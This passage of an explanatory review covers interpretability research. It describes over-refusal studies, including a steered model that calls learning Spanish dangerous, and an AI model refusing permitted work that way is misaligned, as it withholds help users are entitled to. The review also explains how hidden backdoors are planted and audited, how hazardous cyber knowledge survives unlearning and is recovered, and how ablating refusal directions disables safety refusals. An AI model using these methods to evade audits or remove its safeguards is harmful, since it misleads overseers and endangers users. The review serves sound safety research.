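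Sometimes this suppression happens by mistake. Suppose a user asks for the title of a paper by a researcher whose name is familiar to the model but whose papers are not. The familiar name can switch off the default "can't answer" circuit, and the model then invents a title. Someone who had found only that circuit might expect the model to decline to answer whenever it lacks an answer. Predicting when it will invent one requires knowing how strongly the recognition features respond to each name, and whether that strength corresponds to what the model can recall.

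### Behaviour that waits for a trigger

Under harm pressure, the overridden mechanism is active, so researchers can observe it. A dormant mechanism leaves little or no trace in the activations until something activates it. The standard example is a backdoor, a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. To test detection methods, researchers often build backdoors into model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known hidden behaviour.

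In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), a study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, Shone and Dunlap tested whether individual MLP neurons can expose behaviour that a model has learned but does not show. 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese press report on the study, describes one of the models, which was trained to bring up Israeli food only once the year was 2027. None of the audit prompts mentioned 2027, so the behaviour never appeared.

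Running more prompts of the same kind would not have helped, because a behaviour that depends on the date could be absent from millions of conversations in 2026 and then affect every user on 1 January 2027.

A mechanism can be present in a model's weights even if no prompt contains its trigger. A neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation, so researchers can work out which words it would promote without activating it. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the base model, which showed where training had changed the neurons.

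They tested the approach in a blind audit of 68 fine-tuned models, of which 58 had a hidden behaviour and 10 served as controls. The auditor was an AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, and it examined each model three times with each of three sets of tools. 新智元 gives the following success rates for the 58 models with something to find:

| What the auditor could use | Correct audits |
|---|---|
| The model's outputs | 40% |
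| Outputs, and steering along the directions that fine-tuning changed most | 61% |
| Both of these, and neuron readings | 75% |

With neuron readings, the auditor identified the 2027 behaviour in all three attempts. This is good evidence that examining the weights can reveal dormant behaviour that prompts miss. But a quarter of the audits with the best tools failed, and most of the models came from public collections of known test cases. Comparing neurons with their earlier versions also requires the earlier model, which an outside auditor may not have. The success rates don't show how often the auditor would report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none.

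Being able to detect a backdoor does not mean being able to switch it off. In *Ghost Hunt*, a forum post from November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to disable the backdoors in 16 models by steering. A direction from a published probe that Anthropic had designed to catch models with backdoors worked no better than random directions. A direction derived from the trigger did better, but a user who suspects a backdoor usually doesn't know the trigger, and anyone who did could keep it out of the prompts.

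### Unlearning that hides what it should remove

Dormant mechanisms also matter when developers want a model to lose a capability. Unlearning is further training intended to remove particular knowledge, such as how to attack computer systems, from a finished model. Developers usually check the result with an exam. If the model's score drops to guessing level, they may conclude that the knowledge is gone.

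Shone and Dunlap tested 23 models that had undergone unlearning for cybersecurity on 1,987 multiple-choice questions. According to 新智元, some scored close to 25%, the rate expected from guessing, when they had to choose among the letters A to D. The researchers then removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of each answer. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer still ranked first on most of the questions the model had answered correctly before unlearning.

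The unlearning methods seemed to hide the answers in two ways. In some models, text about cybersecurity triggered a disruption of the internal computation, so the mechanism that hides the knowledge lies dormant until the subject comes up. The methods that looked most successful on the ordinary exam worked this way. In other models, the answer seemed to form in the middle layers and then get suppressed near the output. Training had made certain neurons that are active on all text 3 to 50 times more active, and hundreds of times more active with a method called TAR. This suppression is closer to an override than to dormancy, although the exam results look the same.

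Shone and Dunlap confirmed part of this by intervening. With two of the methods, K-FADE and CUT, unlearning shifted the model's activations in a consistent direction whenever the model read a cybersecurity question. When they removed only that direction, the correct answer ranked first on 72% to 84% of questions, up from 32% to 47%. Deleting a single direction can't supply the answers to hundreds of questions, so the information must still have been in the network.

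In several other models, returning a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their state before unlearning made some of the correct answers rank first again. This evidence is slightly weaker, because restoring the old neurons could put back some information that unlearning had removed, but a few dozen neurons are unlikely to have held much of it.

Nine of the 23 models did not meet the criterion, so unlearning may have removed the knowledge from some of them. Ranking the correct answer above three others is also easier than producing it unaided, let alone carrying out an attack. Shone and Dunlap write only that most of the methods they tested "appear to hide" hazardous knowledge.

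In a 2024 experiment, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger had reached a similar conclusion without looking inside the models. They retrained models on some of the facts that unlearning should have removed, then tested them on other facts of the same kind that could not be inferred from the first set. Accuracy recovered to 88% of its level before unlearning. The retraining could not have taught the models those other facts, so the models must have retained them.

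Rewording a question is sometimes enough to bring out knowledge that a model seemed to have lost. *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026), a post from Microsoft Research, reports that models which seemed on standard tests to have forgotten something gave different results when researchers changed the questions and used strategic prompts. According to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026), the researchers recovered supposedly forgotten facts in up to 84.3% of tests, which is the highest figure, not the average. The attack needs no access to the model's weights.

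A stricter test of removal compares the model with one that never trained on the material. Anthropic used this standard to evaluate GRAM, a way of training a model so that each hazardous subject has its own module, which developers can later delete. In models with between 50 million and 5 billion parameters, deleting a module removed the capability about as well as leaving the data out of training, without harming general performance. Restoring the capability with further training was also about as hard as in models that had never seen the data. After an ordinary unlearning method, a small amount of fine-tuning brought the knowledge back. But GRAM separates the subjects during training, so it can't remove knowledge from a model already trained in the usual way.

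## Can a behaviour survive the removal of its mechanism?

Removing the parts that produce a behaviour does not always remove the behaviour. To check whether they had overlooked any name movers in GPT-2 Small, Wang and colleagues ablated the three they had found, all at once. To their surprise, the model's preference for the correct name fell by only 5%.

Researchers call this self-repair. When they ablate one component, later components change their outputs and make up part of the loss.

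### The backup heads

Wang and colleagues repeated their path patching on the damaged model and found heads that now directly raised the logit of the correct name. They called the eight strongest "backup name movers". In the intact model, four of these closely resembled the name movers, two attended equally to both names and copied them, one favoured the repeated name, and one seemed to track the subject of the clause.

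In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured more closely how backup heads take over when the name movers are removed. Ablating the three name movers reduced the gap between the two names' logits from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backup heads' direct contribution to that gap rose from 0.57 to 1.68. To check that this increase was sustaining the behaviour, the researchers ablated the name movers again but froze the backup heads at their original outputs, which reduced the gap by a further 0.57. The correct name's logit was still about 1.7 higher than the other name's.

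### Direct and total effect

A component's direct effect and total effect on the score differ here. The direct effect is what the component's output adds to the score when everything else stays fixed. The total effect is how much the score changes when researchers alter the component and let everything downstream respond, as in an ordinary ablation.

Suppose that a head adds 2.0 to the correct answer's logit. Once researchers ablate it, later heads add 1.4 more than they did before:

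change in direct effect = −2.0

total change = −2.0 + 1.4 = −0.6

self-repair = −0.6 − (−2.0) = 1.4

Ablating the head causes a loss of only 0.6, less than a third of what the head was contributing. An automated search that discards every component with an effect below 1.0 will discard this head. It may discard the later heads too, because ablating them in the intact model could have little effect.

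A loss of 0.6 can also arise without any backup. Suppose a later MLP layer always cancels 70% of what the head writes, so the head adds 2.0 and the MLP layer subtracts 1.4. Ablating the head removes both terms, and the loss is again 0.6. Here 0.6 accurately measures the head's net contribution. An ablation alone cannot distinguish this case from one with a backup.

### From one circuit to ordinary text

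In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found both patterns in a larger model, a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. For each layer, they compared the layer's direct effect on the model's top answer with the effect of ablating the layer. For most prompts and layers, ablation did less damage than the direct effect implied, although it should do at least as much because it also disturbs any later layers that depend on the missing output.

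In the examples they examined, ablating one attention layer increased the direct effect of one later attention layer and left the others almost unchanged. Late MLP layers that normally lower the logit of the top answer also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where these responses were strongest, they restored about 70% of the loss. (The name comes from the mythical monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off.)

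Wang and colleagues had guessed that dropout caused self-repair. Dropout is a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that the network learns not to depend on any one of them. But the Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so self-repair can't require it. McGrath and colleagues conjectured that ordinary training might occasionally break components and so have a similar effect, but they did not test this.

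In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied single attention heads on ordinary text, rather than whole layers on factual prompts. They ablated each head in Pythia-1B across a million tokens of its training data, and ran similar tests on other models. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens the model did better without the head. A head's average repair is therefore a poor guide to how much repair will occur on a particular prompt.

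Part of the repair came from a step that researchers often ignore. Before a transformer converts the residual stream into logits, it divides the stream by a measure of its overall size. Ablating a head often shrinks the stream, so the division leaves every other contribution slightly larger:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

S and S′ are the normalisation divisors before and after the head is ablated. If S/S′ is 1.02, the original logit is 15 and the head contributed 0.5, the logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. Without the rescaling it would have fallen by 0.5, so the rescaling makes up more than half of the loss, even though no other component has changed its behaviour.

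Rushing and Nanda estimated that rescaling offset around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but warned against treating the figure as precise. Rescaling seems to matter much less in some other settings. When Gong and colleagues held the divisors used in rescaling fixed in GPT-2 Small, the backup heads kept about 80% of their increase in importance.

Another part came from small groups of MLP neurons that had been partly cancelling the head's output and did so less after the head was ablated. The neurons involved differed from prompt to prompt.

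Rushing and Nanda suggested that models have backups because many layers make successive corrections to a provisional answer. If the name movers are missing, the stream still contains the signal that the sentence needs a name, and a later head that can copy names may respond to it. In support, they found that the backup heads also copy names on some ordinary text, and that these heads began copying names when given the version of the stream that the name movers normally receive. However, the heads that copy information from the previous token, and the induction heads that use it, did not seem to undergo self-repair, so the explanation can't cover every component.

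### Do backups switch on?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that a "backup" component already responds before ablation, and that ablation only changes what it responds to. On this account, the term "backup" is misleading because it suggests a component that waits for a failure.

They asked four chat models whether short factual statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, carried slightly more than half of the verdict. Instead of ablating the core, they set it to several levels between its value on a statement and its value on a matching statement with the opposite truth value. A component that switches on should stay flat until the signal falls far enough and then jump. One that responds all the time should change steadily. The researchers fitted a straight line:

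contribution = b + γλ

Here λ is 1 when the core has its normal value, 0 halfway between the two values and −1 at the opposite value. The slope γ is the change in the later component's contribution per unit of λ, and b is its contribution when λ is 0. Suppose b is 0.3 and γ is −0.5. In the intact model the component contributes 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, so it slightly opposes the correct verdict. With the core at the halfway point it contributes 0.3. The same rule produces both values, but a researcher who saw only those values might conclude that a backup had switched on.

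Of 81 later components that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three levels predicted the contributions at two intermediate levels fairly well. On the name-completion task in GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads the researchers could test followed the rule, all with negative slopes.

This is good evidence against a sudden switch, at least for these components. The evidence is weaker for Ahmad and colleagues' claim that one rule explains all self-repair. Their main experiments cover a single task with a one-word answer, and they chose components whose outputs promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. Three of the GPT-2 heads did not follow the rule. In Gong and colleagues' own figures, the backup heads already contributed 0.57 before anyone removed the name movers, which fits the newer account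 better than their description of those heads as dormant.

The experiment also shows a problem with ablation itself. Suppose a core neuron has a value of 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false counterpart. Removing the neuron's information about truth would mean setting it to the neutral value, 4. Zero ablation sets it to 0, which is far past the value for "false" and corresponds to λ = −4 on the true statement. The network may therefore be responding to a strong signal in the opposite direction rather than to the loss of a signal.

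Cancellation is also common without ablation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) compared the outputs of neighbouring layers on about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven model families, each layer's output tended to point partly against the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. The pattern developed during training, and the strength of the correction depended on how much the previous layer had written. Ablating a layer should therefore remove some of the next layer's correction. But GPT-2 was one of the two families without the pattern, so this pattern can't explain the original backup heads.

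### Several solutions at once

A behaviour can also survive because the network had more than one way of producing it from the start. Wang and colleagues proposed a completeness test to catch circuits that leave out a parallel route. They removed the same components from the circuit and the full model, then checked whether the two still behaved alike. Their circuit passed when they removed random sets of heads or whole groups, such as the name movers. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, they found some for which the circuit's score and the model's differed by as much as 3.09, or 87% of the intact model's score. So a circuit can reproduce a model's normal behaviour well and still poorly predict what the model will do once damaged.

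Small networks trained on modular addition show how a network can split a task between parallel solutions. Modular addition is clock arithmetic, where three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Earlier researchers had found a network that represents each number as a point on a circle and adds the angles. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add numbers modulo 59 and found that some used a different method.

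The "clock" method multiplies the coordinates of the two points to obtain the sum of their angles. The "pizza" method takes the point midway between them and works out which slice of the circle it lies in. The two methods give each candidate answer c a different score:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

In both formulas, a and b are the numbers to be added and w sets the spacing of the numbers around the circle. The extra factor in the pizza formula is the midpoint's distance from the centre. On a 12-hour clock, 2 and 8 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre and the factor is 0. Every candidate answer then gets the same score, so the scores can't be used to pick out the correct one.

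The networks compensated for this by using several circles with different spacings, so that a pair nearly opposite on one circle was usually closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a pizza network, it answered 32.8% of the sums correctly, compared with 91.4% when they kept three. A researcher who found one circle and called it the addition circuit would have identified the right method but missed most of what makes the network accurate.

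Which method a network learned depended on its design, particularly how much it could use attention. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the two methods are versions of one abstract algorithm, related to a theorem about recovering a number from its remainders. This view helps explain what such networks have in common, but researchers ablate particular neurons and directions, so the lower-level differences still determine what an ablation will do.

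Nikankin and colleagues concluded in 2024 that the language models they studied did ordinary arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or memorised answers. Individual neurons respond to simple patterns, such as a number within a certain range, and promote answers that fit. The model produces the correct answer because many of these heuristics promote it. The heuristics overlap, so disabling one might change the answers to a few sums and leave most of them correct.

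### Editing a fact somewhere else

Researchers often support a claim about where a model stores something by changing that part of the model and checking that the output changes. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023, *Does Localization Inform Editing?*) tested whether the place where a fact seems to be stored is also the best place to edit that fact.

The study used 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, could complete correctly. To locate each fact, the researchers used causal tracing, a form of denoising. They added random noise to the subject of a prompt so that the model could no longer give the right answer, then restored the original activations in a few neighbouring MLP layers at a time. The more a restoration raised the probability of the right answer, the more information about the fact those layers seemed to carry.

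They then tried to make the model assert something false, using an editing method called ROME that changes the weights of one MLP layer. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in the edits' success. Adding the tracing result for each fact raised this to 94.8%.

Those figures make the comparison look more one-sided than it was. ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But they also tried other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across all of these, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

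"Does Localization Inform Editing?" suggests that information accumulates over many layers, so an edit in one layer can override what others supply. The paper still maintains that causal tracing reveals where a model carries information, but treats this as a different question from where to intervene.

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) developed a way to find the best possible edit at a given location. They found that edits at random locations could work as well as retraining the whole model. They conclude that a successful edit is little or no evidence that the edited location encodes the behaviour.

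*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) defends localisation, provided that researchers target the right components. Some components supply a fact to the residual stream, while others turn it into an answer in the required format. Methods that select components by their direct effect on the output tend to find the second kind. Editing those can change the answer to a familiar question but leave the fact available in another format. Editing the components that supply the fact was more robust. The two positions are compatible because many different edits may each be enough to change one answer, while far fewer remove the knowledge behind it.

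### Lesions in brains and networks

Neuroscientists face a similar problem with lesion studies, in which they infer what a brain region does from the abilities lost after damage to it. If an ability survives, the region may have had no part in it, or other regions may have compensated. Biologists call it degeneracy when different structures can perform the same function, and Bayat Makou and colleagues apply the term to their interchangeable circuits. The Transmitter essay *Trading places* warns neuroscientists and machine learning researchers against assigning a function to a set of neurons just because silencing them changes behaviour. In the worst case, the number of interventions needed to fully understand a circuit could grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

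An ablation that changes nothing doesn't show that the component was idle. The component may have a large direct effect that later components make up for when it is removed. Researchers can check by also measuring the direct effect, or by freezing later components during the ablation. Rushing and Nanda think self-repair rarely hides the most important parts of a circuit, because it is usually incomplete and those parts matter far more than the rest. Moderately important components are easier to misjudge.

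Removing a circuit also does not show that the behaviour has gone. Someone who wants to eliminate a behaviour has to test for it again after the removal and, if it persists, look for what now produces it. Checking every combination of components in advance is rarely practical, as He and colleagues' counts of interventions suggest.

Gong and colleagues narrow the search by removing a known set of components, then looking for others whose ablation now matters more than before. After removing the three name movers, they identified the backup heads with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that examined only the intact model. They also proved that measuring one component at a time in the intact model cannot find some backups, because a completely dormant backup can give the same results as a useless component.

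The method worked less well elsewhere. Across 12 tests involving four kinds of mechanism, its rankings correlated only weakly with how much repair each head did, averaging 0.12. It also finds only the components that take over after one particular removal. If researchers remove those too, they have to search again, because other components may take over in turn.

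## Does locating refusal tell us when a model will refuse?

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied this behaviour in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They compared each model's activations on harmful and harmless instructions, and found one direction in the residual stream that seemed to control refusal. Erasing it made the models stop refusing harmful instructions, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

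"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" called the direction necessary and sufficient for refusal, and the direction had passed the usual test for each. The result held in all 13 models, and erasing the direction barely changed scores on most unrelated benchmarks, so the effect seemed specific. People understandably took this as the discovery of the refusal mechanism.

Arditi and colleagues presented their work as an existence proof and said they did not know what the direction means. It might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal.

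Finding a refusal direction also does not identify the circuit that produces it. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) later traced the components that produce the direction in OLMo-3-7B, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The MLP layers supplied 38% of the signal. The rest came from the attention heads and was spread so widely that 67 heads were needed to account for 80% of it.

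### More than one direction

The first revision was to the claim that a single direction controls refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families for other directions that control it. Adding more of such a direction had to make refusal steadily more likely, and removing it had to stop the model refusing harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones.

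They found whole families of such directions, which they describe as cones:

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, where no λ is negative and at least one is positive

The b's are perpendicular directions that each influence refusal, and r is any mixture of them. Every model tested had cones of up to five dimensions, although some mixtures in the larger cones affected refusal only weakly, particularly in small models.

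Several refusal directions could still belong to one mechanism, even if they are perpendicular, because a later layer can make the amount along one depend on the amount along another. Suppose an activation is (3, 4), where the numbers are the amounts along two perpendicular refusal directions. Because the directions are perpendicular, removing the second gives (3, 0) and leaves the first amount at 3. But if a later layer adds half of the second amount to the first, the first becomes 3 + 2 = 5 in the intact model and stays at 3 in the altered one.

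Wollschläger and colleagues saw this happen in real models, so they adopted a stricter criterion, under which two directions are independent only if removing either one doesn't change how strongly the other is represented at any layer. They still found several directions that approximately met this criterion and influenced refusal. Each new direction had a weaker effect than the ones before it, but a much stronger effect than a random direction. In a small Gemma model, intervening on several directions at once had a larger effect than intervening on one, as we would expect if the directions belong to different mechanisms.

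This is good evidence that the 2024 direction is not the only one, but weaker evidence about what the models do on ordinary requests. Makelov and colleagues showed that a search for directions with a large effect can turn up pathways that are normally dormant. Wollschläger and colleagues checked one of their independent directions and found that specially constructed text could change how strongly the model represents it. So the direction responds to input, though perhaps not to the kind users normally write. They also optimised every direction towards the same target responses, which may have kept them from finding more varied mechanisms.

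*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. The directions differed, though those for safety refusals were more like one another than like those for requests that were unclear or beyond the model's abilities. Steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The paper proposes that all refusals share a core of features, while other features affect the style of each kind. Different directions can therefore have similar effects, as the copying circuits for common and rare words did. But ablating one direction left other components of refusal in place, so the directions are not fully interchangeable.

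### Registering harm without refusing

Arditi and colleagues' doubt about what their direction means turned out to matter. *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, summarises an experiment in which Zhao and colleagues (2025) separated harmfulness from refusal. A chat model processes the user's instruction and then a few fixed tokens that mark where its reply begins. Zhao and colleagues found a direction for harmfulness at the instruction and one for refusal at the tokens after it, and intervening on the two had separable effects. A successfully jailbroken model could comply with a request while still representing it as harmful.

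Reblitz-Richardson found a similar separation in GPT-OSS-20B, the reasoning model from the maze experiment. The harmfulness direction distinguished harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, but its cosine similarity with a refusal direction measured further on was only 0.16. The similarity depends heavily on where researchers measure the directions. At the end of the instruction, it was 0.98, largely because the comparisons used to compute the two directions there overlap.

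Detecting harmfulness is therefore not the same as detecting refusal. If a probe finds harm in 95% of a set of dangerous requests, we can't conclude that the model will refuse 95% of them, because something between the harm signal and the output may prevent a refusal. Similarly, Claude 3.5 Haiku kept choosing answers under harm pressure while its harm-detecting features were active.

### The same intervention in three model families

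Reblitz-Richardson also removed a single refusal direction, built the same way, from models in three families. The table gives the share of harmful requests each model refused and its accuracy on 48 multiple-choice questions about right and wrong.

| Model | Refusals before | Refusals after | Moral judgement before | Moral judgement after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 57.5% | 0% | 75% | 79% |
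| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 0% | 87.5% | 81.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 47.5% | 75% | 60.4% |

In OLMo and Qwen, the intervention eliminated refusal on these requests. In Llama, about half of the refusals remained. Other refusal directions may have produced the remaining refusals, or later components may have compensated through self-repair. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

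Afterwards, probes could still detect moral content in all three models with 100% accuracy. But this measure could miss a large loss of information, since in OLMo the same kind of probe had scored 100% at every stage of training that Reblitz-Richardson examined. In the behavioural test, Llama's correct moral judgements fell from 36 to 29, while removing random directions of the same size left its accuracy almost unchanged. With a half-strength intervention, Llama gave four fewer correct answers while still refusing 90% of the harmful requests. Llama apparently also uses something in the "refusal direction" for moral judgement.

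To find out what refusal depends on, Reblitz-Richardson used pairs of similar requests, such as one for help embezzling an employer's funds and one for help managing them honestly. Copying activations from one request to the other changes the signal along the refusal direction. Reblitz-Richardson measured how much of that change remains after copying only the part of the activations that encodes moral content. At the same layer in both models, 85% of the change remained in Llama and 43% in OLMo. At the layer used for the main OLMo analysis, only about 24% remained, and widening the set of moral directions from 3 to 16 did not raise that figure.

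Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo depends on a narrow harm signal, while refusal in Llama draws on moral content more broadly. This difference is plausible but rests on few examples. The OLMo analysis used 42 pairs, and its gap between refusal and moral judgement was not statistically reliable when tested directly. The result for Qwen was inconclusive.

The measurements also concern an internal signal rather than refusals themselves. In another of the study's experiments, Reblitz-Richardson removed OLMo's refusal direction by a different method, from the activations at a single layer while the model ran. Refusals on the same set of harmful requests rose from 62% to 78%. The model now refused 33 of the 38 requests it had been answering and accepted 17 of the 62 it had been refusing, though its replies to those 17 agreed at first and then redirected the user. Removing any one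 of five random directions changed none of the 100 outcomes.

The direction clearly influences refusal in OLMo, but removing it can lead to fewer or more refusals, depending on the removal method. A claim that the direction is "necessary for refusal" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies that method.

### Different kinds of refusal

A model may refuse because a request is dangerous, because it asks for something private, or because the model has misread a harmless request. A direction found by studying one kind of refusal may not account for the others.

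*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) compared two kinds of refusal in Gemma-2-9B. One set of prompts asked for harmful information, and the other asked about the model itself, such as what its system prompt (the developer's hidden instructions) is. Without ablation, the model refused every prompt in both sets. Ablating features associated with harmful content reduced the refusal rate for harmful requests to 55% but left the rate for questions about the model at 100%. Ablating features associated with questions about the model reduced the refusal rate for those questions to 35%, while the rate for harmful requests was still 95%.

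The second half of this apparent separation is mostly a change in wording. The 35% comes from a classifier that looks for typical refusal phrases. A language model used as a judge classified most of the lost refusals as evasions and detected hardly any more disclosure than before. Each set also contained only 10 to 20 test prompts. The result for harmful requests is firmer because the judge did detect more compliance there.

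Khindkar and Povarova then added the direction for harmful content while the model was refusing questions about itself. The model still refused most of them, but its use of words about harm and danger rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens. Random directions of the same size had no such effect. Intervening on a "refusal direction" can therefore change how a model refuses without much changing whether it refuses.

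Turning up the features was also usually not enough to make the model refuse. When the researchers raised the features for harmful content to their normal level on harmful requests, the model refused eight of 50 harmless questions and answered the other 42. One of the questions it refused was how to learn Spanish, which it called "a complex and potentially dangerous endeavor".

Mistaken refusals, or over-refusals, also seem to work differently from correct ones. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, gave Llama-3.1-8B harmless tasks involving alarming text, such as classifying the sentiment of a sentence about killing someone. They computed one direction from refusals of harmful requests and another from over-refusals. The cosine similarity between the two reached only 0.41.

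Removing the direction for harmful requests lowered refusals of those requests from 65% to 20% and over-refusals from 55% to 25%. An intervention that took the task into account eliminated the over-refusals, though refusals of harmful requests still fell to 30%. Maskey and colleagues conclude that over-refusal depends on the task. In a larger set of 12 tasks, the model refused the same text under some instructions and accepted it under others. Predicting a refusal therefore requires knowing what the user wants done with a sentence as well as whether the sentence is alarming. The main analysis of over-refusal used 48 cases from two tasks, translation and sentiment, so it is less certain how the directions vary across other tasks.

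This study and Reblitz-Richardson's used the same Llama model, but after the intervention it refused 20% of harmful requests in one and 47.5% in the other. The requests and the details of the intervention differed, so neither number is a fixed property of the model.

### Refusals that form during reasoning

All the models in the 2024 study began their replies immediately. Reasoning models first write out a chain of thought, and a refusal can develop at any point in it. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, tested four open reasoning models on 1,946 prompts, some clearly harmful and others borderline. For each prompt, they generated five chains of thought, and five final answers from each chain. They scored each answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance).

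Whether a model refuses can depend on which chain of thought it happens to write, as well as on the prompt. Suppose every answer following one chain scores 0 and every answer following another scores 1. The standard deviation across all the answers is then 0.5, but within each chain it is 0. All four models had prompts close to this extreme, and fixing the chain of thought reduced the variation on many others. The models also refused many prompts every time, particularly Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B.

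On the prompts where the chain mattered most, the first sentence from one of the smaller models often determined the outcome. In one example from Yamaguchi and colleagues, two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning led to average scores of 0.98 and 0.00, over 15 continuations each. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome emerged more gradually.

On prompts like these, the activations before the reasoning begins are the same every time, but the model sometimes refuses and sometimes complies. Even a complete understanding of those activations could give only a probability of refusal. A more definite forecast would have to account for the text the model writes next, which is partly random.

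Removing a single direction was also less precise in these models. It made all four comply more often, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models, and scores on harmless reasoning tests typically fell by 5% to 30%. Reblitz-Richardson reports a more negative result for GPT-OSS-20B. One candidate direction changed 4% of refusals, another changed none, and a third changed 88%, but only by making the text incoherent. The two studies used different prompts and computed their directions differently, and Reblitz-Richardson excluded incoherent answers. These differences may explain much of the disagreement.

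### Different weights, similar refusals

The studies so far mostly altered activations. Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, looked for refusal in the weights and tried to strengthen it. Each row of a weight matrix produces one number in a layer's output. The researchers used two standard methods to rank rows by how strongly they push the model towards complying with harmful requests rather than refusing them, then set the highest-ranked rows to zero.

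In Llama-3.1-8B, this raised refusals of requests involving hate or crime to between 82% and 95%, whereas the original model refused at most 49% in any category. The choice of rows within layers also mattered. In a direct comparison on crime, one method's rows produced a refusal rate of 93%, while random rows from the same layers averaged 26%.

Yet the two methods chose almost entirely different rows. In each of the four models tested, only 3% to 6% of the rows that either method ranked in its top 1% were in the top 1% for both. A researcher using either method alone could have presented its rows as the location of refusal, with equally good evidence. Eswar and colleagues avoid this mistake. They claim that each set is sufficient to produce refusals and that random rows are not, but they say explicitly that they are not claiming either set is necessary or unique.

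Their tests on harmless requests show that an edit's results on the prompts used to develop it can be a poor guide to its effects on other prompts. The models edited for hate and crime refused at most 8% of the harmless prompts matched to the harmful ones. But on a benchmark of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, refusals rose from 30% to between 57% and 88%.

### A causal handle is not a forecast

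A causal handle is something that researchers can alter to change a behaviour. The 2024 study found one for refusal, and the later work narrows the claims that it supports:

| Claim | Standing after the later studies |
|---|---|
| Altering one direction can change how often a model refuses | Holds in many open chat models, but only partly in Llama-3.1-8B and less cleanly in reasoning models |
| There is only one such direction | False in the models that Wollschläger and colleagues tested |
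| The direction represents refusal itself | Unsettled; it may also carry information about harm, moral content or wording |
| A model that represents a request as harmful will refuse it | False |
| The direction's existence indicates which requests the model will refuse | Unsupported |

The last claim fails even if everything in the 2024 study is right. Suppose two models each refuse whenever the activation along its refusal direction exceeds 2. That activation depends on how dangerous the request is in model A, and on how many alarming words the request contains in model B.

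| Request | Amount in A | A's response | Amount in B | B's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to "kill" a frozen computer program | 0.5 | Complies | 3 | Refuses |
| A dangerous request in mild language | 3 | Refuses | 0.5 | Complies |

Setting the amount to 0 makes both models comply with both requests, and adding 4 makes them refuse both, so the direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal in each model. Without these interventions, however, the models respond in opposite ways to each request. They differ in how they get from a request to an amount along the direction, and neither intervention tests that, because both override it.

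OLMo and Llama each have a direction that influences refusal, but they differ in how often they refuse. Reblitz-Richardson gave them requests that became more harmful in intent while the wording stayed similar. OLMo refused only about 17% of those at the most harmful level, whereas Llama refused nine out of ten in its baseline test. The samples were small, but the gap is large, and Reblitz-Richardson found it by running the models on those requests.

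## Can an internal sign of deception show whether a model will deceive?

Anyone can check a forecast about refusals by running the model and reading its output. Deception is harder to check this way because successful deception looks like honesty, so many researchers hope to detect it from the model's internals. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that nobody can yet test whether such a detector works, because there are too few examples that are clearly deceptive or clearly honest.

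### What a detector would have to detect

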